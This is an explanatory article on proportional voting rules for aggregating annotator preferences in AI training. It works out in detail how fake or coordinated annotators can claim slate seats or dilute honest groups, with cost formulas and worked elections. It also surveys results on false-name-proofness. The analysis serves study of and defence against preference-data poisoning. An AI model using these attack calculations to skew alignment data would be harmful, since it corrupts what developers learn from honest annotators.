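# Fabricated cohesion: fake and coordinated annotators in proportional preference aggregation

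## Cohesive groups, proportional voting rules and preference data for AI

Proportional preference aggregation combines many people's judgments into a short list of options, so that any large enough group of people who approve the same options gets a share of the list in proportion to its size. The idea comes from voting theory, and researchers have recently proposed it for training and steering AI models, whose developers depend on judgments from people who often disagree. Fabricated cohesion means creating such a group artificially, either with fake accounts that all approve the same options or with real people who agree to approve options they do not support.

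Suppose a developer wants to choose ten principles for a model to follow, and asks 900 people to approve or reject each principle on a long list. Someone who wants a particular principle chosen controls 100 more accounts, and each approves only that principle. The developer now has 1,000 ballots. With ten places to fill, a proportional rule gives one place to every 100 like-minded ballots, so it selects the principle even if all 900 honest annotators rejected it. If the developer instead chose the ten principles with the most approvals, 100 out of 1,000 would probably be too few.

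The case is hypothetical. No developer has announced training a model on the output of such a rule, and the worry is based mostly on theorems and on evidence from other settings.

### Preference data, reward models and RLHF

An annotator is a person, or an account that passes for one, whose judgments a developer uses to train or steer a model. Most of these judgments are comparisons in which the annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. A large collection of these choices is called preference data.

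A reward model is a separate model that learns from the picks to give any response a single score. It usually follows the Bradley–Terry model, in which an annotator prefers response y to response y′ with probability σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where r is the score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

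*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that this standard procedure treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. In the idealised case, with unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each response any score, the procedure ranks responses exactly as the Borda count does, by how often each response beats a randomly drawn alternative. Many developers go further and reduce the labels on each comparison to a majority vote before training.

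Dominik Peters (2024) illustrates the consequence with a toy example in *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence*. If 60% of annotators dislike emojis and 40% enjoy them, and each prompt is decided by a separate vote, the training data disfavor emojis in 100% of cases. Such disagreement is not rare, as Peters quotes a survey of RLHF's open problems in which agreement rates, between annotators or between annotators and researchers, range from 63% to 77%.

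Human judgment can shape a model through comparisons, and also through a written list of principles. In Constitutional AI, a model refers to such a list when it gives feedback on responses in place of a person. Somebody has to choose the principles, and if many people take part, the choice is effectively an election.

The vocabulary of elections carries over quite directly to preference data. Annotators are the voters, and the candidates are statements, principles or responses. The slate, which the voting literature calls a committee, is the k options that a rule selects, and its places are called seats. An approval ballot is the set of options that one annotator marks as acceptable.

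### What the guarantees promise

The simplest way to fill a slate is to take the k options with the most approvals. *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) points out that if 51% of voters approve one set of k candidates and the other 49% approve a different set, the majority takes every seat. The paper's remedy starts from the idea that, with n ballots and k seats, every n/k voters can reasonably claim one seat. The number n/k is called the quota, and in the opening case it is 1,000/10 = 100.

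A group's claim also requires agreement, because people who approve no option in common cannot name one they all want. Aᵢ is the set of options that annotator i approves, and W is the slate. A group is ℓ-cohesive if it contains at least ℓ·n/k annotators who all approve at least ℓ of the same options. The guarantees below are listed from weak to strong.

- Justified representation (JR): every 1-cohesive group contains at least one member i with |Aᵢ ∩ W| ≥ 1. In words, a quota of annotators who share an option cannot all end up with nothing.
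- Proportional justified representation (PJR): for every ℓ and every ℓ-cohesive group, at least ℓ options on the slate have the approval of some member of the group, |(∪Aᵢ) ∩ W| ≥ ℓ. The group gets its seats, though different members may like different ones.
- Extended justified representation (EJR): for every ℓ, every ℓ-cohesive group contains at least one member i with |Aᵢ ∩ W| ≥ ℓ. Some single member likes as many seats as the whole group is owed.
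- EJR+: there is no option c outside the slate, and no ℓ, for which at least ℓ·n/k annotators all approve c while each of them approves fewer than ℓ options on the slate. Agreement on one missing option is enough for a complaint.

A small profile distinguishes all four. Eight annotators choose a slate of four, so the quota is two. Annotators 1 and 2 approve {a, b, c}, annotators 3 and 4 approve {a, b, d}, annotators 5 and 6 approve {e, g}, and annotators 7 and 8 approve {f, g}.

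| Slate | Strongest guarantee it meets | Why it fails the next one |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | none | Annotators 5 to 8 all approve g, and none of them approves anything on the slate. |
| a, e, f, g | JR | Annotators 1 to 4 make up two quotas and share a and b, but the slate holds only one option that any of them approves. |
| c, d, e, f | PJR | Annotators 1 to 4 now have two options between them, c and d, but no one of them approves both. |
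| a, b, e, f | EJR | Annotators 5 to 8 make up two quotas and all approve the missing g, yet each approves only one option on the slate. |
| a, b, e, g | EJR+ | |

In the fourth row, annotators 5 to 8 have only g in common, so they are not 2-cohesive and EJR guarantees them just one seat between them, however close their views. *Robust and Verifiable Proportionality Axioms for Multiwinner Voting* (Brill and Peters, 2023) introduced EJR+ to deal with groups like this one. (This is Jannik Peters, not the Peters cited above.) The paper cites earlier experiments in which large cohesive groups were so uncommon that a randomly chosen slate satisfied EJR with non-negligible probability.

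Honest annotators who broadly agree seldom approve exactly the same options, while accounts under a single controller can easily do so. The guarantees of PJR and EJR therefore apply most reliably to the kind of group that is easiest to fake. This follows from the definitions, but nobody has measured how much it matters with real annotators. EJR+ reduces the difference between honest and fake groups because it also covers looser, more natural groups.

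EJR+ is also easy to check. Deciding whether a slate satisfies EJR is computationally intractable in general, but checking EJR+ only requires counting, for each unselected option and each ℓ, the option's approvers who approve fewer than ℓ of the selected options. An outside auditor with the ballots could therefore check whether the slate is proportional to them, but this would not show whether the ballots came from people.

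All four guarantees set a minimum for what a group gets but no maximum. In the second row of the table, annotators 5 to 8 cast half the ballots and like three of the four seats, and the outcome still satisfies JR. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025), which applies JR to the comments that an online platform highlights, raises a related doubt that there could be "perverse" sets that satisfy JR although most people approve of nothing in them.

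### How three rules fill a slate

Several slates usually satisfy a guarantee, so a voting rule chooses among them. Three rules come up often in this literature.

Sequential Phragmén, which dates from the 1890s, can be described in terms of money. Every annotator earns at the same steady rate, and every option costs 1. As soon as the approvers of an option together hold 1, they buy it and their balances drop to zero. In the profile above, a, b and g have four approvers each, so their approvers can afford one of them when every annotator has saved a quarter. Annotators 1 to 4 buy a (a tie-break decides between a and b), and annotators 5 to 8 buy g. Once everyone has earned another quarter, annotators 1 to 4 buy b. The last seat goes to e or f, whose two approvers have been saving since they bought g, ahead of c and d, whose approvers have just spent their savings on b.

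The Method of Equal Shares gives each annotator a budget of k/n at the start, here one half. Each option again costs 1, so a quota of annotators has exactly enough money for one seat. At each step, the rule buys the option whose approvers can cover the price with the smallest maximum payment per person. It buys a, b and g, and each approver pays a quarter per option. Annotators 1 to 4 then have no money left. Annotators 5 to 8 have a quarter each, which is too little for e or f, because each of those options needs a half from both of its approvers. The rule stops with three options, and another procedure has to fill the fourth seat.

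Proportional Approval Voting (PAV), which Thorvald Thiele proposed in the same decade as Phragmén's rule, scores whole slates and uses no money. An annotator who approves j options on a slate contributes 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/j to its score, and the rule picks the slate with the highest total. Each additional approved option adds less to an annotator's contribution, which makes room for minorities. In the example, {a, b, e, g} and {a, b, f, g} both score 11, {a, b, e, f} scores 10, and {a, b, c, d}, which gives every seat to one half of the annotators, scores 7⅓.

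The weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 lie between two extremes. If every seat counts the same, the rule is a plain count of approvals. If only the first seat counts, it is the Chamberlin–Courant rule, which maximizes the number of people who get at least one option they approve. *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020), a textbook by Martin Lackner and Piotr Skowron, compares these rules on an example with 12 ballots and four seats. Chamberlin–Courant gives every voter at least one option they approve, but two of the seats go to options with a single approver each. PAV gives those two seats to options with wider support, which leaves two voters with no option they approve.

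Brill and Peters show that PAV and the Method of Equal Shares always satisfy EJR+. Sequential Phragmén satisfies PJR+, the corresponding strengthening of PJR, but can fail EJR. PAV is hard to compute exactly, but a local-search version that keeps swapping options while the score improves enough runs fast and still satisfies EJR.

The Method of Equal Shares also always produces a priceable slate, while PAV can fail to, and this bears on how much a group can take beyond its due. A slate is priceable if the approvers of each chosen option could have paid for it out of equal budgets without leaving any group enough money to buy another. Baychkov (2026), in *Beyond the Limits of Welfarism*, gets close to priceability by letting PAV choose slates of varying size and penalising the larger ones, and identifies one of the resulting stability conditions as the part that limits overrepresentation.

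### Groups that nobody has to list

These guarantees are appealing largely because nobody has to decide beforehand which groups matter, whether by age, sex and region or by left and right. For example, people who look after a disabled relative may share a view on how a model should give medical advice, but they would not appear as a group in a census table. If enough of them are among the annotators and they approve the same principle, JR's guarantee applies to them based on their ballots alone.

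The usual alternative is to define the groups first. Halpern, Micha and colleagues describe a common form of this in RLHF, in which a developer clusters annotators by demographics or by the pattern of their preferences and trains a separate reward model for each cluster. If the clusters are demographic, the developer can also use a census to weight them. But demographic clustering misses groups that cut across the categories, and it assumes that people who share an age bracket or a region also share a view.

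But when a census fixes a group's weight, extra ballots from that group do not raise its total. JR and its relatives lack this property because they rely on ballots alone as evidence that a group exists and how large it is. This lets an unforeseen minority claim a seat, but it also lets an invented one do so, and it is hard to see how a rule that uses only ballots could allow the first and prevent the second.

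### How far the proposals have got

*Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne et al., 2022), the earliest of the main proposals, is about online platforms rather than AI training. On the platforms it studies, Polis and Remesh, participants submit comments and agree or disagree with those of others. The paper points out that choosing a few comments based on these votes is the same problem as electing a committee from approval ballots. The practical obstacle is that nobody reads every comment. A Taiwanese discussion of ride-sharing rules had 197 comments, and the average participant voted on about ten.

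They propose an adaptive version of PAV, which shows each new participant the comments that look promising based on the votes so far. In simulations on 13 Polis datasets, with missing votes filled in statistically and 20 votes per participant, the best version reached the level that certifies EJR in 83% of cases. A plain approval count fell short of that level in 38% of cases, even using all the votes. On a mix of two politically opposed Reddit forums, again using all the votes, the plain count left about a quarter of voters with at most one comment they approved, while a PAV-style rule left fewer than a tenth in that position.

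Halpern, Kehne and colleagues prove that a method which fixes its questions in advance can need impractically many participants, but they note that it prevents voters from influencing what other voters see. In an adaptive system, a fake account could affect the choices put to honest participants as well as the final count.

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to options that nobody has written yet. Participants describe their opinions in free text. A language model then predicts how much each participant would agree with any given statement, and writes new statements to suit a chosen set of participants. The process builds the slate one statement at a time and aims for balanced justified representation, a stronger form of JR that also matches each statement to an equal share of the participants. The proof assumes that the language model does both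 tasks perfectly, and the experiments test how close it comes.

The pilot produced five statements from the views of 100 US residents on abortion policy. In a second sample of 100, 84 people said that the statement matched to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) then introduced PROSE, a practical tool that runs on GPT-4o and needs only a slate length and some text about each user. Both systems work on real opinions, but they produce summaries for people to read. A fake participant would have to supply a plausible opinion in words, which is easy now that language models can write one.

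Dominik Peters comes closest to model training. He proposes treating each prompt in RLHF as a round of voting and using a rule such as Phragmén's, which favours annotators who have been on the winning side less often. If 30% of the voters agree on an option in every round, they would then approve the outcome in at least 30% of rounds. In the emoji example, about 40% of prompts would come out in favour of emojis.

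He openly acknowledges that the method still lacks the preference data it needs, in which each label is linked to its annotator so that the rule can follow the same person across prompts. He also acknowledges that no one knows whether proportionality in the labels would survive fitting a reward model and the reinforcement learning that follows. In practice, a tally per annotator is a tally per account, so the design would award shares to accounts.

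Peters also suggests letting several language models vote on each next word of a text, an idea that still needs a prototype. Another suggestion is virtual democracy, in which a preference model trained on each person's opinions votes on that person's behalf. He and his co-authors have what he calls preliminary evidence from people's judgments about self-driving-car accidents, where proportional rules took several perspectives into account while Borda-style voting made majoritarian choices.

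The newest work applies proportional rules when a model answers a question, rather than during training. Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, start from a scheme in which a model consults simulations of individual people when asked a contentious question. They use a budget-based rule to choose perhaps ten simulations out of a thousand, under a guarantee in the PJR+ family. On political questions and personal advice, the rule met the guarantee more often than random choice or ordinary clustering. However, the tests measured only how well the chosen simulations represented the pool of simulations, not how well they represented the people being simulated. Several of the researchers work at Meta, so at least one large developer takes an interest, but the paper is a research proposal and reports no deployment.

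None of this amounts to adoption. The closest example is Collective Constitutional AI, a project involving Anthropic in which members of the public suggested principles and voted on them, and the results were used to train an experimental model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey that covers the governance of alignment, reports that this model showed less social bias than one trained on a standard constitution. However, the method for selecting principles had no JR-type guarantee, and the survey concludes that attempts to democratise alignment do not seem to have been "meaningfully adopted". Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that a small number of decision-makers still make most design choices centrally.

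### Where a hundred matching ballots can come from

The developer has 1,000 ballots, 100 of which approve only one principle. In the opening case, one person cast all 100 through sybils, the computer science term for fake accounts that pass as separate people. The 900 honest annotators lose a seat to someone entitled to a single ballot.

The same 100 ballots could come from 100 real annotators who have agreed to misreport their preferences, perhaps because somebody pays them or because they have traded support with another group. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford online textbook on learning from human preferences, warns that annotators may label strategically if they believe that certain patterns bring them better outcomes.

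Or the ballots could come from 100 members of an association for deaf people, who read the list together, noticed a principle about captions and sign language, and approved it because they want it. They also coordinated, perhaps more openly than the paid group, but their cohesion is not fabricated. They are the kind of minority that JR is meant to protect.

A voting rule's output depends only on the ballots, so the rule must return the same slate in all these cases. If it satisfies JR, that slate must give the principle its seat. Any method of telling the cases apart has to come from outside the rule, and it differs from case to case. Checking that each account belongs to a distinct person would remove the sybils but not the paid annotators. Penalizing suspiciously similar ballots might catch the paid annotators, but it would also penalize the deaf association. A better rule cannot eliminate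 the motive to misreport either, since voting theorists have proved that, under mild conditions, proportional rules always leave some incentive to do so.

The slate can also overrepresent the association's members relative to the public when every annotator is real and every ballot is sincere. If members sign up as annotators far more readily than other people do, they may cast a tenth of the ballots while making up a much smaller part of the public. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the slate is supposed to represent the people who took part or the people the model will serve. JR, PJR and EJR are defined only in terms of the people who took part.

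## How many fake annotators it takes to claim a seat

In the opening case, one person used 100 accounts to take one of ten places from 900 honest annotators. The figure of 100 comes from the quota that the fake ballots must meet, and adding those ballots also raises the quota.

Let n be the number of ballots that other people cast, and m the number that the attacker controls, including the attacker's own. There are n + m ballots in total, so the quota is (n + m)/k. If all m ballots approve the same ℓ options, they form an ℓ-cohesive group as soon as

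m ≥ ℓ(n + m)/k.

Collecting the terms in m on the left gives m(k − ℓ) ≥ ℓn, and therefore

m ≥ ℓn/(k − ℓ).

With n = 900 honest annotators and k = 10 seats, an attacker needs 900/9 = 100 fake ballots to claim one seat and 1,800/8 = 225 to claim two. Three seats take 2,700/7 ≈ 385.7, which rounds up to 386. The second seat requires 125 more ballots and the third another 161, because each fake ballot also raises the quota for every seat. Half the slate takes 900 fake ballots, as many as the honest annotators cast. No number of fakes guarantees the whole slate, since the attacker's share of the ballots is always below 100%.

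The number of fake annotators it takes to claim a seat is calculated from the definition of a cohesive group, not measured. It applies to every rule that satisfies PJR or EJR, whatever the honest annotators approve, so an attacker can work it out without seeing any honest ballots.

These guarantees are also stronger for fake annotators who submit identical ballots than for honest ones. Under PJR, a real group's seats may go to options that most of its members dislike. But if every ballot in a group entitled to ℓ seats lists the same ℓ options and nothing else, satisfying PJR requires selecting all ℓ of them.

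An attacker who divides the fake ballots between options can take more than one seat even under JR, the weakest guarantee. *Trading Proportionality for Strategic Robustness in Multi-Winner Approval Voting* (2026) uses an even simpler requirement, under which an option must be on the slate if a full quota of ballots approve that option and no other. To take two seats under such a rule, the attacker puts one option on half of the fake ballots and a second option on the other half. With 900 honest ballots, this takes 226 fakes in two piles of 113. That is one more than the formula gives, because each pile has to reach the quota of 112.6 separately.

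A coordinated bloc needs fewer members if its organiser recruits them from people who are already taking part, because the total then stays at 900 and the quota at 90. Each recruit also removes an honest ballot.

| Guaranteed seats out of 10 | Fake ballots added to 900 honest ones | Real annotators recruited from among the 900 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90 |
| 2 | 225 | 180 |
| 3 | 386 | 270 |
| 5 | 900 | 450 |
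| 9 | 8,100 | 810 |

The right-hand column also applies to sybils if the developer closes recruitment at 900 people, because each fake account then takes an honest annotator's place.

### Fake share and slate length

The formula is easier to remember in terms of the fake share, s = m/(n + m). A bloc with share s holds ks quotas, so it is guaranteed ⌊ks⌋ seats (ks rounded down). A bloc with less than 1/k of the ballots is guaranteed none. With ten seats, any fake share from 10% up to just under 20% guarantees exactly one seat, so an attacker who pays for each account has reason to stop at a threshold such as 10%.

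Longer slates lower the threshold. Against 900 honest ballots, guaranteeing one seat takes 225 fake ballots if the slate has five places, 100 if it has ten, 48 if it has 20 and 10 if it has 100. But each seat on a longer slate is a smaller share of it, and guaranteeing a tenth of the slate takes 100 fake ballots whether it has 10, 20 or 100 places. The lower threshold therefore matters most when a single entry can do harm, as one bad principle might in a list that a model has to follow.

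Some existing experiments are so small that very few fakes would be needed. In the abortion pilot in *Generative Social Choice*, 25 coordinated fakes added to the 100 participants would have had a claim to one of the five statements. Halpern and colleagues simulated slates of up to ten comments on Polis datasets with between 87 and 1,000 voters. For a slate of ten, guaranteeing a place would take 10 extra ballots in the smallest dataset and 112 in the largest.

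Elections on Polkadot, a blockchain whose users elect the operators that add new blocks, are at the other extreme. *Approval-Based Committee Voting in Practice* (Boehmer, Brill and colleagues, 2023) collected 496 of these elections and analysed them with 300 seats, where the threshold is a third of one percent. By the same formula, an attacker would need only 161 extra ballots to claim a seat even in the largest election, which had 48,025 voters. But Polkadot weights each ballot by the tokens its owner holds, so splitting one holding among 161 accounts adds nothing, and an attacker has to own a third of one percent of the voting tokens. Annotation has no such limit unless a developer adds one.

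A designer could also raise the threshold directly. *Trading Proportionality for Strategic Robustness in Multi-Winner Approval Voting* defines a weakened requirement that guarantees an option a seat only when d quotas of ballots approve it alone. An attacker then needs dn/(k − d) fake annotators to claim a first seat, which for d = 2 is 225 instead of 100. Honest minorities face the same higher threshold. If the deaf association's 100 members approve only the principle about captions, they lose the guarantee they had under the original requirement.

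### Joining a real group or diluting one

An attacker can also add fakes to a real group that is too small to qualify. Suppose 60 of the 900 honest annotators already approve a principle that the attacker wants. They are below the quota of 90, so they have no guarantee. With m fakes added, the group has 60 + m members and the quota is (900 + m)/10. The group reaches the quota when 9m ≥ 300, so 34 fakes are enough: 94 of the 934 ballots then approve the principle, and the quota is 93.4. In general, a real group of r members needs at least (ℓn − kr)/(k − ℓ) fakes to qualify for ℓ seats, if its members share ℓ options.

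Relying on 60 real annotators lets the attacker use 66 fewer accounts, but it adds a risk. If even one of them also likes a popular principle that the rule has selected, JR is satisfied and the rule can leave out the attacker's principle. An all-fake bloc avoids this risk because it has no such members.

The same weakness appears as a shortage of money under the Method of Equal Shares, which gives each of the 934 annotators a budget of 10/934. The 94 approvers together hold 1.006, barely more than the price of one seat. If the 60 real members have already spent half of their money on other principles, the group holds only about 0.69 and cannot buy the seat. Joining a group therefore takes the fewest fake annotators when its members approve few other principles, or when the slate does not yet include any that they approve.

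Fake annotators can also take a guarantee away from others. Suppose that 95 of the 900 honest annotators approve a principle. They exceed the quota of 90, so JR protects them. If the attacker adds 50 ballots that do not approve the principle, the quota rises to 95, which the group still meets. A 51st such ballot raises the quota to 95.1, and the group loses its protection. More generally, a group of g annotators with a claim to one seat loses it once m exceeds kg − n.

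Dilution is easier than claiming a seat here because the 51 ballots do not have to agree with one another. They could approve random options, or be blank if the rule counts blank ballots in n. This would also make them hard to find by looking for accounts that vote alike. Adding 51 honest newcomers with other interests would raise the quota by the same amount.

The two effects also occur together. When the attacker in the opening case adds 100 ballots to win a seat, the quota rises from 90 to 100. Any real group of 90 to 99 people who share only one option then loses its guarantee, even if the attacker doesn't know the group exists. The group may still get its seat, because the rule has to fill the whole slate.

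### A small election, step by step

This example uses a slate of three so that every payment is easy to follow. Five voters approve {a, a′}, three approve {b}, and one attacker approves {x}. The Method of Equal Shares runs first, and sequential Phragmén then fills any remaining seats. *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* recommends this completion, in which voters keep their unspent money and then all earn more at the same rate until the slate is full.

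There are nine ballots, so the quota is three and everyone starts with 3/9 = 1/3.

1. The five supporters of a can buy it for 1/5 each. The supporters of b would have to pay 1/3 each, and the attacker cannot afford x alone. The rule picks the lowest payment per person, so it buys a (a tie-break prefers a to a′). Its supporters have 1/3 − 1/5 = 2/15 left each, or 2/3 together.
2. That is too little for a′. The three supporters of b have exactly 1, so they buy b and have nothing left.
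3. Nobody can afford anything else, so the completion begins. The supporters of a′ need another 1/3 between the five of them, which takes 1/15 of a unit of time. The attacker needs another 2/3 alone, which takes ten times as long. The third seat goes to a′.

The slate is {a, b, a′}. Now the attacker creates three clones, so four ballots approve x. The formula gives the same number for n = 8 and k = 3, since 8/2 = 4. There are 12 ballots, the quota is four, and everyone starts with 3/12 = 1/4.

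1. The five supporters of a again buy it for 1/5 each. They have 1/20 left each, or 1/4 together.
2. The four ballots for x hold exactly 1, so they buy x. The three supporters of b hold only 3/4.
3. In the completion, the supporters of b need another 1/4 between the three of them, which takes 1/12 of a unit of time. The supporters of a′ need another 3/4 between five, which takes 3/20. The third seat goes to b.

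The slate is now {a, x, b}. The supporters of b keep their seat, but it is no longer guaranteed, because the quota is now four ballots and they have three. The five voters who wanted a′, the largest group, lose their second seat. That seat was never guaranteed, which would have taken six ballots out of nine. They held it because they had more money left than anyone else, and after the attack the supporters of b had the most left.

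Two clones would have been enough for the attacker. There would then be 11 ballots, each with a budget of 3/11, and three of them would support b and another three x. Once a had been bought, neither group of three could quite afford its option, but both would reach the price after 2/33 of a unit of time, well before the supporters of a′. The rule would select {a, b, x}, even though three ballots are fewer than the quota of 11/3. With only one clone, the slate would still be {a, b, a′}.

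### More seats require more options

The formula for ℓ seats assumes that the attacker's ballots all approve the same ℓ options. If they approve only x, 386 fake annotators guarantee just one seat, the same as 100, because x can fill only one seat.

*Proportionality and the Limits of Welfarism* (Peters and Skowron, 2019), which introduced the Method of Equal Shares, gives an example of how the number of shared options can limit a group's claim. Six voters fill 12 seats from 15 candidates. The first three voters share three candidates and each approves one more of their own, while each of the other three approves three candidates whom nobody else supports. The first three voters are half the electorate, so their size would entitle them to six seats. PAV gives them only the three candidates they share, and this satisfies EJR. Phragmén's rule gives them all six of their candidates. An attacker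 who holds half the ballots but has only three useful options is therefore guaranteed only three seats.

Whether the attacker can get more options onto the list depends on who writes it. If a developer fixes 50 candidate principles and only one suits the attacker, a large bloc gains little more than a small one. If participants may submit options, the attacker can word the same demand three ways, approve all three with every account, and take three seats with 386 ballots. On a platform like Polis, the limit holds only if someone merges near-duplicates before the count, and that person must decide when two principles are the same.

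Halpern and colleagues suggest a submission deadline so that every comment is available early enough for people to vote on it. A deadline would help only a little against an attacker, because it would stop them from adding options after seeing how the vote is going, but not from submitting several in advance.

*Generative Social Choice* removes the limit in a different way. A language model writes the statements from participants' own words, so a group of fake participants could influence what the options say. The method also allows the same statement to appear more than once in the slate, for the sensible reason that a large part of the public may hold one identical view. Since each place serves roughly one quota of participants, a fake bloc of several quotas whose members accept only one statement can claim several places with copies of it, give or take a ballot for rounding.

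Limiting the number of approvals per ballot does not help much either. Polkadot allows each voter up to 16, so no group can share more than 16 options or claim more than 16 seats under PJR. But a bloc large enough for 30 of the 300 seats could split its ballots in a ratio of 16 to 14, with the first part approving 16 candidates and the second approving 14 others.

### When a seat costs less than the formula

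The formula gives a number of fake annotators that guarantees the attacker a seat, but fewer are often enough. This is partly because the rules protect somewhat smaller groups than the definitions require.

Under PAV, suppose all 900 honest annotators approve the same ten principles. If all ten are on the slate, the last one adds 1/10 to each honest annotator's score, or 90 points in total. Replacing it with x loses those 90 points and gains one point per fake ballot, so PAV makes the replacement once there are 91 fakes, not 100. Similarly, two seats take 201 fake ballots instead of 225, and three take 338 instead of 386. Identical honest ballots are the hardest case for an attacker because, however the honest annotators vote, removing at least one of the ten principles loses at most 90 of their points.

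The lower numbers correspond to the Droop quota, under which a group needs slightly more than n/(k + 1) ballots, instead of the n/k required by the Hare quota. Aziz and colleagues note that their proofs also work with the Droop quota, and *Proportionality from Sampled Approvals* (2026) defines versions of JR for thresholds between the two. With 91 fakes there are 991 ballots, and 991/11 is just over 90, so the fakes qualify. In the small election, the attacker who won with three of the 11 ballots had also passed this lower threshold.

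An attacker needs far fewer fakes when honest ballots are scattered. Suppose each of the 900 honest annotators approves a single option, and 100 options get nine approvers each. No honest group comes near a quota, so none is guaranteed a seat. Ten fakes who approve x then form the largest group, and PAV, sequential Phragmén and the completed Method of Equal Shares all give them a seat. With 100 fakes, the attacker could make ten groups of ten, each approving a different option, and take the entire slate with a tenth of the ballots. That slate would satisfy JR, PJR, EJR and EJR+, because no unselected option has close to 100 approvers.

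This is an extreme case, and real annotators would agree on some things. Still, Brill and Peters cite work in which the more realistic statistical models of voting produced little cohesion, and when cohesion is low, many seats go to groups below the quota. An attacker who can estimate how scattered the honest ballots are can plan for a much smaller bloc than the formula gives.

Sparse ballots produce a similar effect even when people agree. In the Taiwanese ride-sharing discussion, the average participant voted on about 5.4% of the comments. If 900 honest annotators voted at that rate, with votes spread evenly, each comment would receive about 48 votes, so even a comment that all 900 would approve would get only about 48 approvals, roughly half a quota. If the rule counts unseen comments as disapproved, 49 fakes who all vote for the same comment give it more approvals than the best-liked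 honest comment would typically have.

Accounts that can choose where to vote can still inflate a comment's support when only the people who voted on it are counted. Suppose 10% of honest annotators like a comment, and about 48 honest annotators see it, of whom five approve. If 20 fake accounts seek it out and approve it, it has 25 approvals from 68 votes. Its measured support rises from 10% to 37%, although the fakes are only about 2% of all accounts.

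The method of Halpern and colleagues avoids much of this because the platform decides which comments each person sees, and the analysis assumes that each set of comments goes to a randomly drawn participant. The same 20 fakes would then usually be asked about other comments, and measured support for the one they favour would rise only to about 12%. But someone with many accounts can choose when to log in, so arrivals may not be random. If they log in to all the accounts while the platform is collecting votes on their preferred comment, the fakes can make up far more than 2% of the people it asks.

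## What voting theory proves about false names and coordinated ballots

Extra accounts benefited whoever opened them under PAV, sequential Phragmén and the Method of Equal Shares. Economists and computer scientists have studied whether another rule could remove the incentive to open them since the early 2000s, first for online auctions and then for elections, and most of their results are negative. Their theorems apply to any rule that counts ballots without knowing who cast them, although they are not about AI training.

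Voting theorists call a rule strategyproof if nobody gains by misreporting preferences on a single ballot, and false-name-proof if nobody gains by casting extra ballots under other names. A rule satisfies participation if nobody does better by abstaining than by casting one honest ballot. Some papers consider only extra ballots that copy the voter's own, which is the easiest attack to carry out, while others let the extra ballots contain anything. A rule that fails against copies also fails against unrestricted extra ballots, so an impossibility result for copies covers both cases.

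### Lying on one ballot and casting several

A rule can be strategyproof and still let someone gain by casting extra ballots. Suppose five annotators rate how blunt a model should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and the developer uses the median. Their ratings are 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, so the result is 5. Each annotator wants the result to be as close as possible to their own rating. The annotator at 2 can't bring it closer by lying, because any rating up to 5 leaves the median unchanged and a higher one would raise it. The same reasoning applies to the others, so no annotator can gain by lying, which is what makes the median strategyproof.

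Suppose the annotator who gave a 2 opens two more accounts and enters 2 with each. The ratings are now 2, 2, 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, and the median drops from 5 to 4. With four extra accounts instead of two, it drops to 2. Conitzer and Yokoo (2010) point out in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* that one person can move an average or median rating almost anywhere this way.

Some median rules withstand extra ballots, but they hardly respond to the voters. *False-name-proof and Strategy-proof Voting Rules under Separable Preferences* (Fioravanti and Massó, 2023) summarises an earlier result that describes every such rule that is also efficient and treats voters alike. Each rule adds n − 1 ballots at a fixed default point to the n real ones and takes the median. With a default of 6, the result for the five annotators above would be 6. The result differs from the default only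 if every annotator's rating is on the same side of it, and then it equals the rating closest to the default.

In the other direction, immunity to extra ballots does bring immunity to lying, as long as the rule satisfies participation and treats voters alike. Fioravanti and Massó prove this in two steps. Take a voter who is considering a lie, and let the voter first cast the dishonest ballot as an addition to the honest one. False-name-proofness means that this brings no gain. Then let the voter withdraw the honest ballot, which by participation brings no gain either. Only the dishonest ballot is left, so lying was never worthwhile. (This proof needs the wider version of false-name-proofness, because the added ballot is not a copy.)

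### When copies must count for nothing

*On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) starts with a voter who adds a copy of their ballot. False-name-proofness means the copy cannot improve the outcome for that voter. Participation applies as if a second person with the same preferences had cast the copy, so it cannot make the outcome worse either. If voters are never indifferent between two outcomes, the outcome must therefore stay the same.

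Repeating this step removes every duplicate. The outcome can depend on which ballots appear, but not on how many people cast each one. If the deaf association's 100 members all submit the same ballot, they count for as much as one member would. This seems incompatible with proportionality, which depends on group size. But approval ballots need a separate proof, because someone who only approves or rejects options may be indifferent between many slates.

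Bonifacio and Fioravanti also show that such a rule must be anonymous, meaning that it ignores who casts which ballot, and cannot be neutral, meaning that it cannot treat all options alike. An example with two voters and two options shows why it cannot be neutral. If one voter prefers x and the other prefers y, swapping the names of the options has the same effect as swapping the voters. An anonymous rule must therefore keep the same winner, although neutrality requires the winner to change.

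Ignoring duplicate ballots does not stop an attacker who varies them. One of the rules in the paper counts each distinct ballot once and adopts every object that appears in more than half of the distinct ballots. Copies don't affect the result, so the rule passes the paper's test. But an attacker who wants x could submit {x}, {x, a}, {x, b} and so on, and each would count in full.

Neutrality becomes possible again if the rule can use chance, but only under severe restrictions. *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2008) considers rules that pick a single winner, possibly at random, from ballots that rank the options. It calls an anonymous rule anonymity-proof if the rule satisfies participation and nobody gains from casting extra ballots of any kind. The neutral anonymity-proof rules are exactly those of the following form.

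1. With some probability p, the rule picks an option uniformly at random and ignores the ballots.
2. Otherwise, it draws a pair of options uniformly at random. If there is at least one ballot and every ballot prefers the same option of the two, that option wins. If not, a fair coin decides.

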